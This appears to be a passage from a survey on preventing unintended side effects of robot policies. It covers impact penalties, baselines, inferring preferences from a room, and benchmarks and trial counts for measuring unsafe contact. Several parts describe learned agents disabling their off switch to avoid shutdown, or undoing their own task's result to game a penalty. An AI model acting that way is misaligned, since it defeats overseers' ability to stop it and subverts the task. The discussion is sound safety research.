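When a person presses the stop button, the robot cannot tell whether its arm was too fast, too low, too close to the vase or simply in the way. Corrections contain more information, but the robot can infer too much from them. In Saisubramanian and her colleagues' method, the robot treats a correction as a sign that every other action in that situation is unacceptable. If the owner guides the cup to the left of the vase, the robot concludes that passing on the right is wrong, even if there was plenty of room. Demonstrations cause the same problem wherever the person's harmless habits differ from the robot's plan.

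The robot can resolve some of this with a short follow-up question, for example by showing the owner the path on the right and asking whether it is acceptable. Saunders and colleagues suggest collecting explanations of what made an action catastrophic, which takes longer but could reduce the number of examples needed. Neither method helps if the robot has no sensor for what the person cares about, such as whether the table is made of wood or glass.

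### When the first mistake is too costly

Feedback given only after a side effect has happened cannot prevent the first occurrence, whether that is a ring on the table or an injured hand, so it suits only side effects that are not safety-critical.

Some formats avoid the first mistake. A robot can ask for approval of an action before carrying it out, or show it in simulation, although the person then has to imagine the consequences. A person can also block an action in advance, but this works only if a last-moment change can still prevent the harm. Saunders and colleagues limited their experiments to such cases. A person can hold back an arm that is moving slowly towards a vase, but may be unable to keep a full cup from spilling once the arm is swinging it too fast. For hazards like this, limits on speed and reach have to be in place before anyone starts teaching the robot.

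## Penalising change in general when the effect was never foreseen

A designer can forbid the robot arm to break a vase only after thinking of it, and an owner can object only after noticing the damage. An impact penalty is meant to work without that foresight or feedback. It penalises the robot for any change to its surroundings or to what can still be done in them.

Researchers developed the main versions between 2018 and 2020 and tested them mostly in gridworlds, small boards on which a simulated robot moves from square to square. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the common form. At each step the robot receives

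r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s the actual state, s′ the baseline and β the weight of the penalty. The baseline is the state with which the penalty compares the actual one, such as what would have happened had the robot done nothing. The function d measures how far the two are apart. Designers can choose the baseline and the measure separately, and a bad choice of either leads to odd behaviour.

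Simple measures of change do not work well. Counting how many things differ from the baseline penalises pushing a box across the floor as much as wedging it into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. Checking whether the robot can still return to the baseline gives the full penalty for any irreversible action, however small. Once a robot has broken eggs for an omelette, it therefore receives no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

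### Measuring what can no longer be done

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, covers every possible state instead of only the baseline. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the robot needs and γ a discount factor. It is 1 if the robot is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. The measure is the average loss over all states:

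d(s; s′) = average over y of max(0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y)).

A simple example world contains only a cup, which is at the near or far end of the table, and a vase, which is whole or broken. Moving the cup or breaking the vase takes one step, and a broken vase cannot be mended. With γ = 0.9 and the state before the delivery as the baseline, the reachabilities are as follows.

| State to be reached | Before the delivery | After it, vase whole | After it, vase broken |
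|---|---|---|---|
| Vase whole, cup at near end | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Vase whole, cup at far end | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase broken, cup at near end | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Vase broken, cup at far end | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average loss | – | 0.0475 | 0.475 |

Breaking the vase makes the penalty ten times as large, although the formula does not mention vases.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used random reward functions for these goals, with no connection to the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the robot could still collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The robot receives

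r − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ is the weight and both sums run over the goals. The method relies on goals being connected. Paint spilled on a factory floor gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, including any that the designers forgot to state. In the gridworld tests, five random goals were enough.

The vertical bars mean that the robot is also penalised for becoming better able to reach a goal. This is meant to discourage it from disabling its off switch. A robot that is about to be switched off can achieve nothing more, so disabling the switch improves its prospects for almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also keep a robot from making changes that people would welcome.

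The future-tasks method turns the penalty into a bonus. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may want the robot to do something else later in the same room. They therefore add

β · D · average over i of E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

to the task reward. Each i is a possible later task, namely reaching one particular state. Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps this takes from the actual state and Nᵢ(s′) the number it takes from the baseline. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. If putting flowers in the vase would take five steps from either state, that task contributes γ⁵. If the arm has broken the vase, it contributes nothing. Since only the larger number of steps counts, the robot cannot earn a bonus by making a later task easier than it would have been anyway. In a world without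 chance events, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

### Setting the weight

Suppose the arm earns 12 points for delivering the cup along the straight path, which breaks the vase, and 10 points by a detour. Suppose also that the measure adds up the losses for several possible later tasks, so that it can exceed 1. The delivery itself removes 0.8, because somebody drinks the water and nobody can use it for anything else. Breaking the vase removes another 0.5. With a weight of w, the arm's options score:

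- detour: 10 − 0.8w
- straight path: 12 − 1.3w
- staying still: 0

The arm takes the detour only if the penalty weight w is between 4 and 12.5. At a weight of 3, it takes the straight path and breaks the vase, and at 13 it stays still and doesn't deliver the cup.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the robot does something useful. If the weight starts at 20 and falls in steps of 1, the arm first delivers the cup at 12, and it takes the detour. In their future-tasks experiments, Krakovna and colleagues similarly chose the highest weight at which the robot still completed its task. This procedure is laborious if the robot must be retrained at every weight, but it errs on the side of caution.

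An impact penalty does not help with the ring that a wet cup leaves on a wooden table, because the ring hardly restricts what anyone can do with the table. If the ring is measured as a loss of 0.01 and fetching a coaster lowers the arm's reward by 0.5 points, the penalty's weight has to exceed 50 before the arm uses the coaster. But the arm makes no deliveries when the weight is above 12.5, so no weight protects the table while the arm still delivers. An impact penalty can only prevent effects that are large compared with those of the task itself.

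The refusal threshold also appeared in the gridworlds. An episode ended when the robot reached its goal, after which it could achieve none of the auxiliary goals, so it received the full penalty of λ. Because the goal was worth 1 point, a robot with λ above 1 never went to it.

### Choosing the baseline

Each of the usual baselines has its own characteristic fault.

| Baseline | The room as it ... | Fault | Illustration at the table |
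|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | was when the robot started | The robot stops changes made by others | A guest reaches for the last biscuit, and the arm moves the plate away |
| Inaction | would be if the robot had never acted | The robot undoes the result of its own task | The arm catches a vase that is rolling off the table, then pushes it off |
| Stepwise inaction | would be if the robot had left out only its latest action | The robot ignores delayed effects | The arm lets go of a vase above the floor |

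Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first fault in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer, and the robot could reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touched the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the robot to take the sushi off the belt, because the dish could not be restored once someone had eaten it.

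For the second fault, the belt carried a vase that would fall off the end and break, and the robot earned a reward for removing it. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty made the robot collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so every further moment with the vase intact counted as a deviation.

Stepwise inaction removes this incentive by penalising each action only once, when the robot takes it. But if the arm drops a vase, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the floor, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing at that step. The robot is therefore never penalised for breaking it. The usual fix is to have a model predict what would follow if the robot did nothing more, both from the state after the action and from the state that would have resulted without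 it. The penalty then compares the two predictions.

The stepwise inaction baseline still has a gap, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate in the 2020 paper with a robot on its way to a shop. If the robot leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once outside, it has no incentive to close the door, because its actions are now compared with doing nothing further, which would also leave the vase broken. Under the inaction baseline, the comparison is with a world where the robot never left and the vase is whole, so closing the door reduces the penalty. The 2018 paper had favoured stepwise inaction, and this example is the main reason the later paper recommends inaction from the start. With that baseline, however, the robot may again put a vase back on the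 belt after being rewarded for removing it. To prevent this, the designer must write the task reward with care, for example by giving points for as long as the vase is off the belt instead of once for removing it.

Turner and colleagues compared several designs on five gridworld tests. Every design with a penalty had a perfect model of the board, except the one that looks only one step ahead.

| Design | Wedging a crate in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off switch | Undoing its own result | Obstructing others |
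|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, one step ahead only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, inaction | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
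| Relative reachability, inaction | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The table is better evidence about baselines than about which of the two measures to choose, because Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise inaction baseline and penalised gains.

It is often unclear what "doing nothing" means for a physical robot. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty when measured against that baseline. A humanoid that does nothing in mid-stride falls over. If it would fall onto a bystander, kicking him while walking past would hardly count as a deviation from the baseline. A designer could instead use "stop and keep your balance" as the baseline, but would then have to define a suitable default for each machine and perhaps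 for each task.

Chance makes the comparison even harder. Suppose a person who walks into the room knocks over the vase one time in ten. The robot should leave the vase alone the nine times it would have survived, and should not hold the person back the tenth time. To do that, it has to know what the person would have done each time without the robot there. A simulator can replay the same events without the robot, but this is impossible in a real kitchen. The proof that the future-tasks method never rewards interference holds only for worlds without chance.

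### The SafeLife experiments

Those gridworlds have dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which a dead cell on a grid comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. A simulated robot moves around this grid and earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, but many of them collapse if it touches a single cell.

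The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the robot. Some boards change at random, so the score averages 1,000 successive states with the robot and 1,000 without it, then measures how far cells would have to move to turn one average into the other. Wainwright and Eckersley regard training on this score as cheating, because the designer would in effect have specified the side effect.

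Their first attempt penalised the robot for every cell that differed from its starting state. On static boards, even the best penalty weight gave what they call quite poor safety, and larger weights stopped the robot from finishing its tasks. On boards with spawners, which keep producing new cells at random, the robot tended to destroy the spawners, much as the restaurant robot took away the sushi.

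Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, brought attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal:

1. For 100,000 steps, the robot moves at random while a network learns to compress what it sees into one number.
2. Making that number large becomes the auxiliary goal, although it has no particular meaning. During the next million steps, a second network learns how well the robot could do at this goal from any situation.
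3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the robot trains on its task with the penalty, whose weight rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares the result with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The researchers changed the schedule slightly for the last two tasks.

| Task | Side effects left | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
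| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, even one meaningless goal helps. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern reduces the robot's ability to achieve very many different goals, so the loss can be detected using almost any goal.

AUP did best on the boards with spawners, where a robot penalised for every difference from the starting state wandered about and usually earned no reward. But on two of the three kinds of board without spawners, that cruder penalty prevented more side effects than AUP, although the robot earned less reward for its task. AUP also slowed the robot on boards with many green cells, where it took about 780 steps per board, compared with 472 without a penalty.

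Two details weaken these results. The robots were tested on the boards they had trained on, eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase when training used more boards. In a second experiment on the easiest task, the standard settings left just over half the side effects instead of 28%, so that figure evidently depends on the boards and the exact training schedule. The same experiment showed that the range of useful weights is narrow. At a final weight of 0.5 the robot became more cautious than at 0.1, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

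All these results are from 2019 and 2020. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that was meant to carry over to other tasks. There seem to be no later SafeLife results, and it is unclear how much better today's larger networks would do.

There also seem to be no published trials of an impact penalty on a physical robot, although a small one could easily have been missed. The closest work in robot planning is *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), in which a simulated robot rearranges blocks and considers how its current plan will affect the effort needed for later tasks. In one example, an ordinary planner moves a block out of the way onto the blue area, which the next task needs to be free. The anticipatory planner uses slightly more effort to put the block on the white area from the start. This works because the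 robot knows which kinds of task may follow, so it protects the owner's vase only if some of those tasks involve the vase.

### Distrusting the stated reward

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats the reward as unreliable instead of penalising change. The robot considers all the rewards that would have served the designer equally well in the surroundings the designer wrote the actual reward for, then acts cautiously with respect to all of them.

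Suppose the designer wrote the arm's reward for a table with a cup and a vase but no laptop. The arm would have behaved the same on that table whether wetting a laptop scored 10, 0 or −100 points, so the written reward contains no information about laptops. If a laptop is later put on the table, a cautious arm assumes that wetting it scores −100 and keeps the cup away from it. The designer only had to write a reward that was right for the original table, without foreseeing laptops.

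That condition is also the method's main weakness, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. If the vase was already there and the designer overlooked it, the method treats the omission as evidence that the vase does not matter. The method also makes the arm equally cautious about every new object. The arm avoids a coaster that appears on the table for the first time just as it would avoid a laptop, and if somebody spreads out a new tablecloth, it might not put the cup down anywhere.

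### Inferring preferences from the state of the room

People have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot arrives. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) used this to infer what people want. In Turner and colleagues' summary, if there are vases in a room, people must have made an effort to avoid them, so the robot should avoid them too.

The more often people have walked past an intact vase, the stronger the evidence that they care about it. Suppose they have passed it 100 times since it was put there, and that someone who did not care about it would knock it over on one pass in 20. The vase would almost certainly have survived if people cared about it, but would have had only a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, chance if they did not. A robot that initially considered these two possibilities equally likely can now be more than 99% sure that people care. After only two passes, it would be 53%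 sure.

Inferring the owner's preferences from the state of the room can handle the ring on the table, which an impact penalty cannot. A well-used wooden table without rings suggests the owner uses coasters, while a table covered in rings suggests the owner does not mind them. The room may also show that some changes are welcome, whereas an impact penalty applies to all of them.

The evidence is only as reliable as the robot's model of how the room came to look as it does. A glass on a shelf that nobody can reach survives whether or not anyone values it, and a laptop that somebody put down a minute ago has had no chance to get wet, so their condition is little evidence of what people want. The method also needs a description of the room in terms of features such as "vase whole", which a person has to supply or the robot has to learn. Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to make a robot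 interfere when things change by themselves, because it treats the starting state as a guide to what people want. The room also contains no evidence about how the robot should treat a guest who has just come in.

### Reversible is not the same as harmless

Impact penalties measure what can still be done after an action, but people care about other things too. A bruise heals and a frightened child calms down, so the penalty for causing either may be very small. Turner and colleagues show mathematically that their penalty is small for actions the robot can easily reverse. This is deliberate, because it lets the robot move crates around, but it also means the penalty protects people poorly.

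Another objection, raised in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), is that attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks method both count only the robot's own options. If a tall robot puts a wheelchair user's laptop on a high shelf, the robot loses almost nothing because it can take the laptop down at any time, but the user can't use the laptop until the robot returns.

Many irreversible changes are harmless or useful, yet a robot incurs about the same penalty for throwing out a mouldy loaf as for throwing out a fresh one. Schimpf and Fluri, who examined relative reachability, AUP and the future-tasks method, object that none of them distinguishes good impact from bad. They add that a robot must sometimes have a large impact to prevent something worse. A household robot, for example, might need to break a window to let out smoke.

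### The measure depends on how the world is described

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so the penalty depends on how the designer divides the world into states. For example, suppose there is no discounting and each state records whether the vase is whole and whether the table is unscratched. Breaking the vase makes half of all states unreachable, and so does scratching the table, so both receive a penalty of 0.5. If each state also records which of 100 places the whole vase stands in, breaking it makes 100 of the vase's 101 possible conditions unreachable, and the penalty for the same damage rises to 0.99.

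Under stepwise inaction, when there are several vases, the penalty halves with each one the robot breaks. If the state has a yes-or-no entry for each vase, breaking the first makes half the states unreachable, breaking the second makes half of the remainder unreachable, and so on. The penalties are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and eventually about 0.001 for the tenth vase. The measure does distinguish one broken vase from ten, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but a robot that has already broken nine is penalised very little for breaking the last.

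One proposal is to weight some states more heavily than others, with weights learned from people. This would help with scratches and vases, but somebody would again have to indicate what matters, which is the work the penalty was supposed to save.

A robot receives no penalty for breaking an object that is missing from its description of the environment. Schimpf and Fluri note that relative reachability and the future-tasks method assume that the robot can observe the complete state, but a robot with one camera can't see a glass behind a laptop. Predictions of what would have happened without the robot also become less reliable with every step.

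### The values are expensive to compute

Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. For an arm with 100 trillion joint configurations, as in the discussion of shields, that makes 10²⁸ pairs, without counting the positions of any objects. Attainable utility preservation needs only one value function per auxiliary goal, which is why Turner and colleagues could use it in SafeLife.

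Approximating the bonus made the future-tasks method less effective in experiments. Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on puzzles in which a simulated robot collects coins and can get boxes stuck against the walls. With two boxes, the robot got both stuck without the bonus and neither stuck with the exact bonus. When a neural network estimated the bonus, an average of 0.53 boxes got stuck. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but using the network reduced the average number of stuck boxes from 3 to 1.04.

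The robot also has to learn these values before they can protect anything. Schimpf and Fluri point out that it must practise either in the real room, where it may break things, or in a simulator, which may not match the room. A world model could supply some of the practice, but its predictions would have the errors described earlier. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) still lists the need to compute these values as one of the three main limitations of attainable utility preservation. The other two are that there is no principled way to set the weight and no guarantee on how often harm occurs.

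### How much information a safe objective needs

An impact penalty is a short formula that is supposed to stand in for an endless list of things people care about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a result about how short such a substitute can be. They consider a machine that knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever policy maximises the stated reward, which depends only on outcomes. Let I be the number of bits of information that the stated reward contains about what the designer really wants. If the results are to be worth at least V on average, on a scale where the best possible outcome is worth 1, then

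I ≥ (1/p) · [ V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)) ].

Here q is slightly more than the value of what the machine would achieve by maximising a random reward. Each possible outcome has an average probability that a capable machine could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these probabilities. The part in square brackets grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because that outcome may be unattainable, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

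With V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the term in brackets is 2.3 bits, so the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Many photographs are larger than that. The bound becomes impractical to meet only when safe outcomes are far rarer. For software that manages an electricity grid, Marklund and colleagues argue that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need millions or billions of them. An arm that can reach only one table can affect much less, which is another reason to limit what a robot can reach.

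The paper attributes catastrophe to competence. A humanoid controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent one that maximised a random reward would rearrange the world. Today's humanoids can still injure someone by falling over, but the paper is about harm on a much larger scale.

The theorem does not settle whether impact penalties can work. Its proof assumes that the value of an outcome is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable, and that the stated reward depends on the environment only through the designer's preferences. Impact penalties violate the second assumption, because the robot calculates them from what it can reach in the actual room. Using them also means assuming, contrary to the first, that people want to keep many of the options they now have. Shah and colleagues' method similarly assumes that people have already arranged the room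 to suit themselves. Both assumptions about people are reasonable for a vase in a living room, but much less reasonable for a superintelligent machine that can create situations no one has ever lived in.

The basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In an extended version, the machine can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues expect this generalisation to help little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

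One theorem gives a positive result for machines that optimise less hard. If a machine has to stay close to a harmless starting policy, then under a mild condition it can do better than that policy with only a few bits of information about what the designer wants. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or penalise a model for departing from its pretrained version. The theorem proves that a suitable degree of restraint exists but not how to find it, so a designer would have to find it by trial and error, as with the weight of an impact penalty.

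## Testing whether unintended behaviours have been ruled out

Whichever of these methods a designer uses, a tester has to check separately whether the arm still breaks vases, because the task success rate does not reflect such side effects.

### Comparing the scene before and after

A tester can record the position and condition of every object before the robot starts work, then look for changes that the task did not require. The tester doesn't need to identify the fragile objects in advance, but the record has to include them. If people or pets also move things around, the tester needs comparison runs in which the robot does nothing, to help tell which changes the robot caused. The tester also has to record what happens during the run, because a robot arm may drop a cup and then put it in the right place, or press on somebody's hand, without leaving any difference at the end.

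Benchmarks often reduce all this to the hard success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without unsafe contact. Let Gᵢ be 1 if the robot completes the task in trial i and 0 otherwise, and let Cᵢ be 1 if unsafe contact occurs. Over N trials,

hard success rate = (1/N) · Σ Gᵢ (1 − Cᵢ).

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this measure. A simulated two-armed robot carries out 80 tasks in an office, a study and two kitchens. Sixty need a single skill, such as picking an apple out of a sink, and 20 combine two to four skills. In the cluttered version, 6 to 15 extra objects stand in the space the arms would normally move through. Contact counts as unsafe if it shifts an object that isn't part of the task by more than 1 centimetre or turns it by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the robot keeps pressing on furniture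 with more than 10 newtons.

The researchers ran three VLA models 1,600 times each in tidy scenes and 1,600 times in cluttered ones.

| Model | Success, tidy | Hard success, tidy | Success, cluttered | Hard success, cluttered | Unsafe contact, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 50% | 47% | 40% | 28% | 39% |
| π0 | 60% | 56% | 47% | 33% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 70% | 66% | 61% | 48% | 32% |

In clutter, about one in five of π0.5's successes and three in ten of π0's involved unsafe contact. Six extra objects caused most of the harm, and adding more made the results only slightly worse, so a tester can find out how a policy behaves in clutter without crowding the table.

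The hard success rate also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from attempts with unsafe contact. Of every 100 attempts by π0.5 in clutter, 48 completed the task safely, 13 completed it with unsafe contact, 19 failed with unsafe contact and 20 failed harmlessly. The hard success rate treats the last three groups alike, although an owner would much prefer a robot that fails harmlessly. This omission matters more for long tasks. When π0.5 had to combine several skills, the share of attempts with unsafe contact rose from 19% to 32%, and all of the increase came from attempts that also failed the task. Testers should therefore report the rate of unsafe contact next to the hard success rate.

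Li and colleagues also trained one version of π0.5 on 8,000 demonstrations from tidy scenes and another on 8,000 from cluttered scenes, then compared them on 12 tasks. In clutter, the hard success rate was 0.158 after tidy training and 0.383 after cluttered training. Part of the difference may come from the cluttered demonstrations, in which a motion planner steered around the obstacles and so showed the robot how to avoid them. On tidy tables, the version trained in tidy scenes did slightly better, with a success rate of 71% against 67%, so a company that tested only on tidy tables would have chosen the version that does far worse in clutter.

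### How much contact is too much

The hard success rate depends heavily on what counts as unsafe. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) counted any contact with an object outside the task as unsafe. In its cluttered scenes, π0 completed 47% of tasks, the same share as in RoboPRO, but its hard success rate was 9.3%. The tasks and simulators also differ, so the definition may not explain all of the difference in hard success rate between the two benchmarks. SafeLIBERO's one-millimetre limit is also strict.

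A strict definition of unintended behaviour penalises a robot for brushing against a cushion, but a lenient one can miss real damage, because a glass that moves only 9 millimetres may still spill. Testers should set the limits before they see the results and make them stricter for a full glass than for a book. These limits don't cover other effects, such as leaving a wet ring on a table or frightening a child.

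### Testing near people's hands

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from SafeLIBERO, includes simulated people. It has 75 tasks in five groups, each with three levels of difficulty. Any breach of a safety rule ends the trial as a failure, so the success rate is already a hard success rate. The researchers trained eight VLA models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, none from the hardest level, and gave each model 10 trials per task for each of three random seeds. π0.5 did best overall, and the table shows its success rates in four of the groups.

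| What the robot has to do | Easiest level | Hardest level | What is new at the hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object by a safe part | 78.7% | 35.3% | The object's orientation |
| Work with a person | 84.7% | 83.3% | The wording of the instruction |
| Avoid objects on the table | 58.0% | 56.7% | The shapes of the objects |
| Avoid an object in a person's hand | 55.3% | 51.3% | The object and the position of the hand |

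Most of the failures were harmless. When π0.5 had to avoid familiar objects on the table, it collided in only 2.7% of trials and failed without a collision in about 39%, for example by hesitating until time ran out. But at the hardest level of the task with the hand, ten times as many demonstrations reduced the collision rate only from 12.7% to 10%, which is still much too high for a robot that works beside people.

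Cui and colleagues then changed one aspect of the table task at a time. Image noise and unfamiliar objects each raised the collision rate from 2.7% to 3.3%, while a new layout raised it to 6.3%. If these comparisons used 150 trials each, like those reported in the table, the new layout increased collisions from about 4 to about 9, and some of that increase could be due to chance. But varying the layout is a natural test for a household robot, since people often move their furniture and belongings.

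They also removed the obstacles to test whether the policy had merely memorised a detour. The arm then took a direct path, which showed that it had not. However, the benchmark exists only in simulation, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot fully reproduce real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable people.

The fifth group tests whether two models refuse dangerous instructions. The models reason about a scene but do not move a robot. One refused 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of those whose danger was well hidden.

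### Long household tasks

A robot tidying a kitchen has many more chances to do damage than one moving a single cup. BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of simulated household chores, and its organisers held a competition in 2025 on 50 of them. A robot that does not finish a chore gets a partial score for the share of the chore's goals that are met at the end, regardless of how it met them.

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rescored the two best policies on 20 of the chores. Under the new rule, a goal counts only if the robot did not drop or mishandle the object on the way and left things like bottles within 30 degrees of upright. For example, a robot that puts three appliances in a cabinet but drops the mixer and leaves the door open scores 0.75 under the old rule and 0.50 under the new one.

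Marking down goals for careless handling lowered the winner's average only from 0.256 to 0.239 and the runner-up's from 0.192 to 0.173. These small drops don't show that the robots were careful, because the robots failed at most of their goals and a missed goal cannot be marked down. When violations were counted directly, each policy had committed some on 19 of the 20 chores. When cooking cabbage, the winner achieved none of its goals but still disturbed or dropped objects such as the chopping board 1.5 times on average.

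A third score adds a goal for each object that the robot should leave alone, such as the chopping board. The robot fails that goal if the object falls or moves more than 10 centimetres. Even a robot that never moved would therefore earn some points. The runner-up achieved nothing in the meat-canning task but scored 0.182 because it left some of the objects undisturbed.

When the study's researchers reran the winning policy with the official software and settings, its scores on three chores differed from the published ones by more than 27%. They suspect that small random differences in how the simulator draws light and shadow caused this. A score from a single run is therefore weak evidence, even in simulation.

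They also had eight robotics experts watch all 500 recordings of the winning policy. The experts saw the robot put a chicken on the shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge. Limits on force and displacement would probably not have flagged a shoe placed neatly in a fridge. To find effects that nobody has thought of, there is still no good substitute for having people watch the robot and write down anything that looks wrong.

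### How many trials are enough

Suppose the arm breaks a vase with probability p on each trip. The chance that it breaks none in n independent trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A test in which an unintended behaviour never appears sets an upper bound on how often it occurs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, puts this bound at 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50, at 95% confidence. The table gives the bound for further numbers of trials, and its last column applies it to a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, if each trial is one movement.

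| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Mistakes a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The third row matches Rachman and colleagues' example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. Three hundred trials without a mistake barely exclude such a robot. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 such trials, which would take 500 hours at a minute each.

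If the arm breaks a vase during the test, the tester can still calculate a bound. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the exact binomial version, which is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer equals δ. Here δ is 1 minus the confidence, or 0.05 in the examples above. A bound of 1% requires about 300 trials with no failures, 470 with one or 630 with two. The confidence, which describes how much the tester trusts the measurement, is chosen separately from the tolerated rate, which is how much breakage the owner will accept.

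Several things can make a bound look better than it is:

- **Dependent trials.** *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a setup or an operator. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 table layouts with 10 runs each, and the layout alone decides whether the vase breaks. The tester then has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is almost 10%.
- **Repeated attempts.** A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials cleanly. If a team tests ten equally bad versions and releases the first to pass, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.
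- **Missed events.** If the camera catches only half of the collisions, the bound doubles. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, makes the same point about drugs. Before trusting a report of no side effects, a reader should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

Testers can find failures faster by choosing difficult situations. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its trials where the policy succeeds about half the time, since small changes can decide the outcome. A policy must then meet five requirements at once, including a grasp success rate of at least 92% and no collisions. But trials chosen for their difficulty don't measure how often the robot fails in ordinary use. A result of no collisions is also hard to interpret without knowing how many trials were run.

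Comparing two policies also takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, a tester needs about 356 trials per policy to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Many of the real-robot tests described in earlier sections had 50 or fewer trials.

### When the bound no longer applies

A bound applies to one policy in one mixture of situations. Suppose a robot arm hits a vase on 0.1% of trips when the vase is in the middle of the table and on 10% when it is near the edge. If the vase was near the edge in 1% of the test trips, the overall rate is about 0.2%. That test result is correct, but the same policy will hit the vase on about 3% of trips in a home where the owner keeps it near the edge 30% of the time.

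A change of users can have the same effect. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms for training policies that choose treatment for simulated people with diabetes. Policies that met their safety limits in training frequently broke them with new patients. Similarly, a household robot tested only with adults might behave unsafely in a family with a toddler. A filter that blocked unsafe actions helped in the diabetes study, but it relied on a learned model of how the patient would respond, which can also be wrong for a new patient.

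The bound also no longer holds when the policy changes. Further training alters the whole network, so a robot that learns to load a dishwasher may get worse at avoiding the vase. *SafeAdapt* (2026) reports that ordinary updates made policies forget their safety constraints, even with methods meant to limit forgetting. It instead calculates in advance a set of network settings that meet the constraints on the earlier task, and moves any update that falls outside this set back into it. This preserved safety in two small gridworlds, but the guarantee covers only situations like those in the earlier task's data. *Physical AI* points out that even changing the number of commands per second, or the number of past images in the input, creates a different system from the one that was tested.

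### Algorithms that can decline to give an answer

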